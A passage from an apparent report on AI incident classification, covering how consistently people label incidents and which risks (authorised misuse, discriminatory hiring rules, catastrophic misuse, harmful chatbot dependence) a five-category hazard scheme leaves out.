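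*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and an outside engineer agreed on how to label all 20 incidents. That is encouraging, but a true disagreement rate of up to about 14 per cent could still produce no disagreements in so small a sample. The two also didn't follow one consistent principle. They labelled invented legal citations by their consequence, legal liability, but a Waymo error by its cause, a gap in testing. A third person might have labelled these incidents differently.

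Judgements about harm and intent are less consistent. Jiao and colleagues had two people code 150 incidents involving children. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. By the usual guideline, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Kappa was 0.58 for whether to flag an incident as a plausible worst case. One of the hardest distinctions was between improper and malicious use, so people are likely to apply any scheme that relies mainly on intent inconsistently.

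Bieringer and colleagues also found the most disagreement about harm. Three of them tagged five incidents, and their tags overlapped by 71 per cent on average, while ChatGPT's overlapped with theirs by only about 55 per cent. Newer models may do better, but automated labels still need checking. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, two labellers using the same written guide disagreed on at least one label in 134 of the 252 incidents they both labelled. A third labeller, the AI model GPT-5.6-luna, then settled the differences by majority.

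Neither of the two broader schemes has good evidence that different people would classify a risk the same way. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users would classify new risks alike. Huwyler reports that all 133 incidents in his sample fitted his taxonomy, but this only shows that there was a category for each one.

People may disagree about whether something is an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the definitions in two large databases. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, and otherwise as a hazard if it plausibly could. EchoLeak, which is not known to have harmed anyone, might therefore be an incident in the first database and a hazard in the second.

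On this evidence, people would probably agree most about whether information leaked and least about whether a hazard would remain with conventional software, because the second question requires them to imagine a different system. A company that adopts the procedure should write down a few decided cases for that question.

### What the five categories leave out

The MIT researchers' second taxonomy sorts risks by their effects into 24 subdomains, which make a good checklist. On a generous reading, the five hazards cover about five of these subdomains: privacy, attacks on AI systems, false information, AI that acts against people's goals, and unreliable performance. The frameworks the researchers reviewed covered eight on average, so gaps are normal, but some of the gaps here are serious.

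Authorised users can misuse a system without hijacking it. If one of the shop's employees asks the agent for a former partner's address, the procedure places the incident under security, because confidential information leaks and an ordinary database search would have revealed it too. The Grok edits belong under AI, because no information leaked and conventional photo software would have required much more skill and time. Jiao and colleagues describe a similar case at a Spanish school, where students used an app to make fake nudes of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so they had no account settings that could have protected them. The main control was the provider's decision about what the app would generate.

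Discrimination can occur in a system that works as its designers intended. Suppose the shop ranks job applicants by their years of uninterrupted work. The program calculates the years correctly but puts people who took time off to care for relatives at the bottom. Security classifications don't help the risk owner place this hazard. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which tests a list of security risks against 6,639 incidents, gives a biased hiring tool as an example of a real AI harm that falls outside the list.

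This case also shows a weakness in the procedure. Conventional software with the same rule would treat carers the same way, so the procedure puts the hazard under "neither", even though it could cause one of the main harms that the AI Act is meant to prevent. The shop should keep the entry open and assign it to the manager who chose the rule. If the program uses AI, the shop should also keep the hazard in its AI register, because recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act.

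Catastrophic misuse is another gap, because a model could give someone accurate help with a biological weapon without any model error or breach of its developer's information security. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers such systemic risks. A shop selling heaters can do little about them beyond choosing its supplier carefully, but a company that develops powerful models needs a separate entry for them, owned by someone who can withhold a release. Past incidents are a poor guide to the likelihood, because a company can't wait for several catastrophes before estimating a rate.

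People can also come to depend on a system in ways that harm them. Jiao and colleagues include the case of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety limit, so checking replies one at a time can't reliably prevent it. They recommend assessing whole conversations, giving guardians some visibility, and requiring the service to get help when a user shows signs of self-harm. The company that runs the chatbot controls all these measures, so it should own the risk.
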